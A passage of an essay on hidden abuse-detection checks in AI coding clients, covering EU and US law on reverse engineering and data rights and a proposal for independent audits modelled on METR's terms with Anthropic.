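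Gyges (2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) argues that METR is too small and too close to the AI companies, some of whose staff share its research centre. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR is open about its social ties, which helps readers judge its work, but its lack of lasting authority is a serious problem. The UK government could have pushed Huawei's equipment out of British networks if the company had stopped cooperating with the Banbury centre, whereas METR could only leave and tell the public why if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

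### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software sold in the EU. It covers installed clients and any remote services that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs in order to work, so it may cover some model services. When the main duties begin on 11 December 2027, products will have to limit the data they process to what their purpose requires, and authorities will be able to demand internal documentation. But most manufacturers can assess their own compliance, so the act won't require an outside audit of every coding agent.

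Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. The altered extension on Cursor's marketplace looks like the kind of incident the act is meant to cover, because it delivered malicious code to users. Claude Code's marker would not have required a report, since it was a deliberate feature and nobody had broken in.

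Data-protection law fits the marker better. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell people what personal data it collects and why. People can ask for a copy of their data, and regulators can inspect a company's premises and systems. The GDPR also gives business customers the right to audit a vendor that processes personal data for them, though vendors often try to offer a certification report instead. Source code may contain no personal data, but a project's Git history normally includes developers' names and email addresses.

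A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent before a program reads information from a user's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. A regulator could reasonably apply this rule to a client that reads the time zone to look for resellers.

Outside researchers are also limited by Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service, which forbid reverse engineering except where the law overrides the ban. In the EU, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract can't take that right away. The right to decompile is narrower. It covers making other software compatible and, after a 2021 ruling by the EU's top court, correcting errors. Searching a client for hidden behaviour doesn't clearly fall under either, so European researchers have a clearer legal right to observe a client than to decompile it.

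In the United States, an exemption from copyright law protects much good-faith security research, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting it under the main computer-crime law. But courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering, so a researcher could still be sued or lose access to the product. Auditors of Codex avoid much of this problem because OpenAI publishes the client under an open-source licence.

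### Can abuse detection stay secret?

Vendors have a reasonable argument for hiding some of their checks. If resellers know which trait gives them away, they can change it. Anthropic similarly says it can't publish some of its safety work because it "could be useful to malicious actors".

A vendor can disclose a check without giving away its details, as Schmalbach proposed for Claude Code. The vendor could say that its client checks for unauthorised resale, uses the time zone and server address to do so, and sends the result with each prompt.

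How much a vendor loses by publishing such a notice depends on where the check runs. If it runs in the client, the notice gives resellers a reason to search a file they already have. Such a notice might have made the marker useless within days instead of 89 days. If the check runs on the vendor's servers, resellers have no file to search, so the vendor loses much less by admitting that the check exists. Vendors that need lasting secrecy therefore have a good reason to keep detection out of the client, but outsiders would then be unable to inspect it.

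The EU's GDPR lets companies protect trade secrets when they answer a request for data, but it doesn't let them use those secrets to refuse all information. In February 2025, the EU's top court ruled on the case of a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It said the company that ran the check had to explain how it had used the customer's data. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide what the customer could see.

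An independent auditor could review the hidden checks in coding agents. The vendor would confidentially give the auditor a list of every check, the code for each one, the rules the vendor's servers apply to the results, and the number of accounts the vendor had restricted because of them. The auditor could then publish the number of checks, the types of data they use, and how often they flag honest users. METR's terms at Anthropic would be a good starting point, particularly the ban on vetoes and the right to comment on redactions.

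Readers would still have to trust the auditor. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement, and METR's heavily redacted report shows why. But a list of hidden checks is easier to test than a judgement about the risks of advanced AI. If an auditor reported that a client contained only two hidden checks and a developer later found a third in the same version, that would show the report was wrong.
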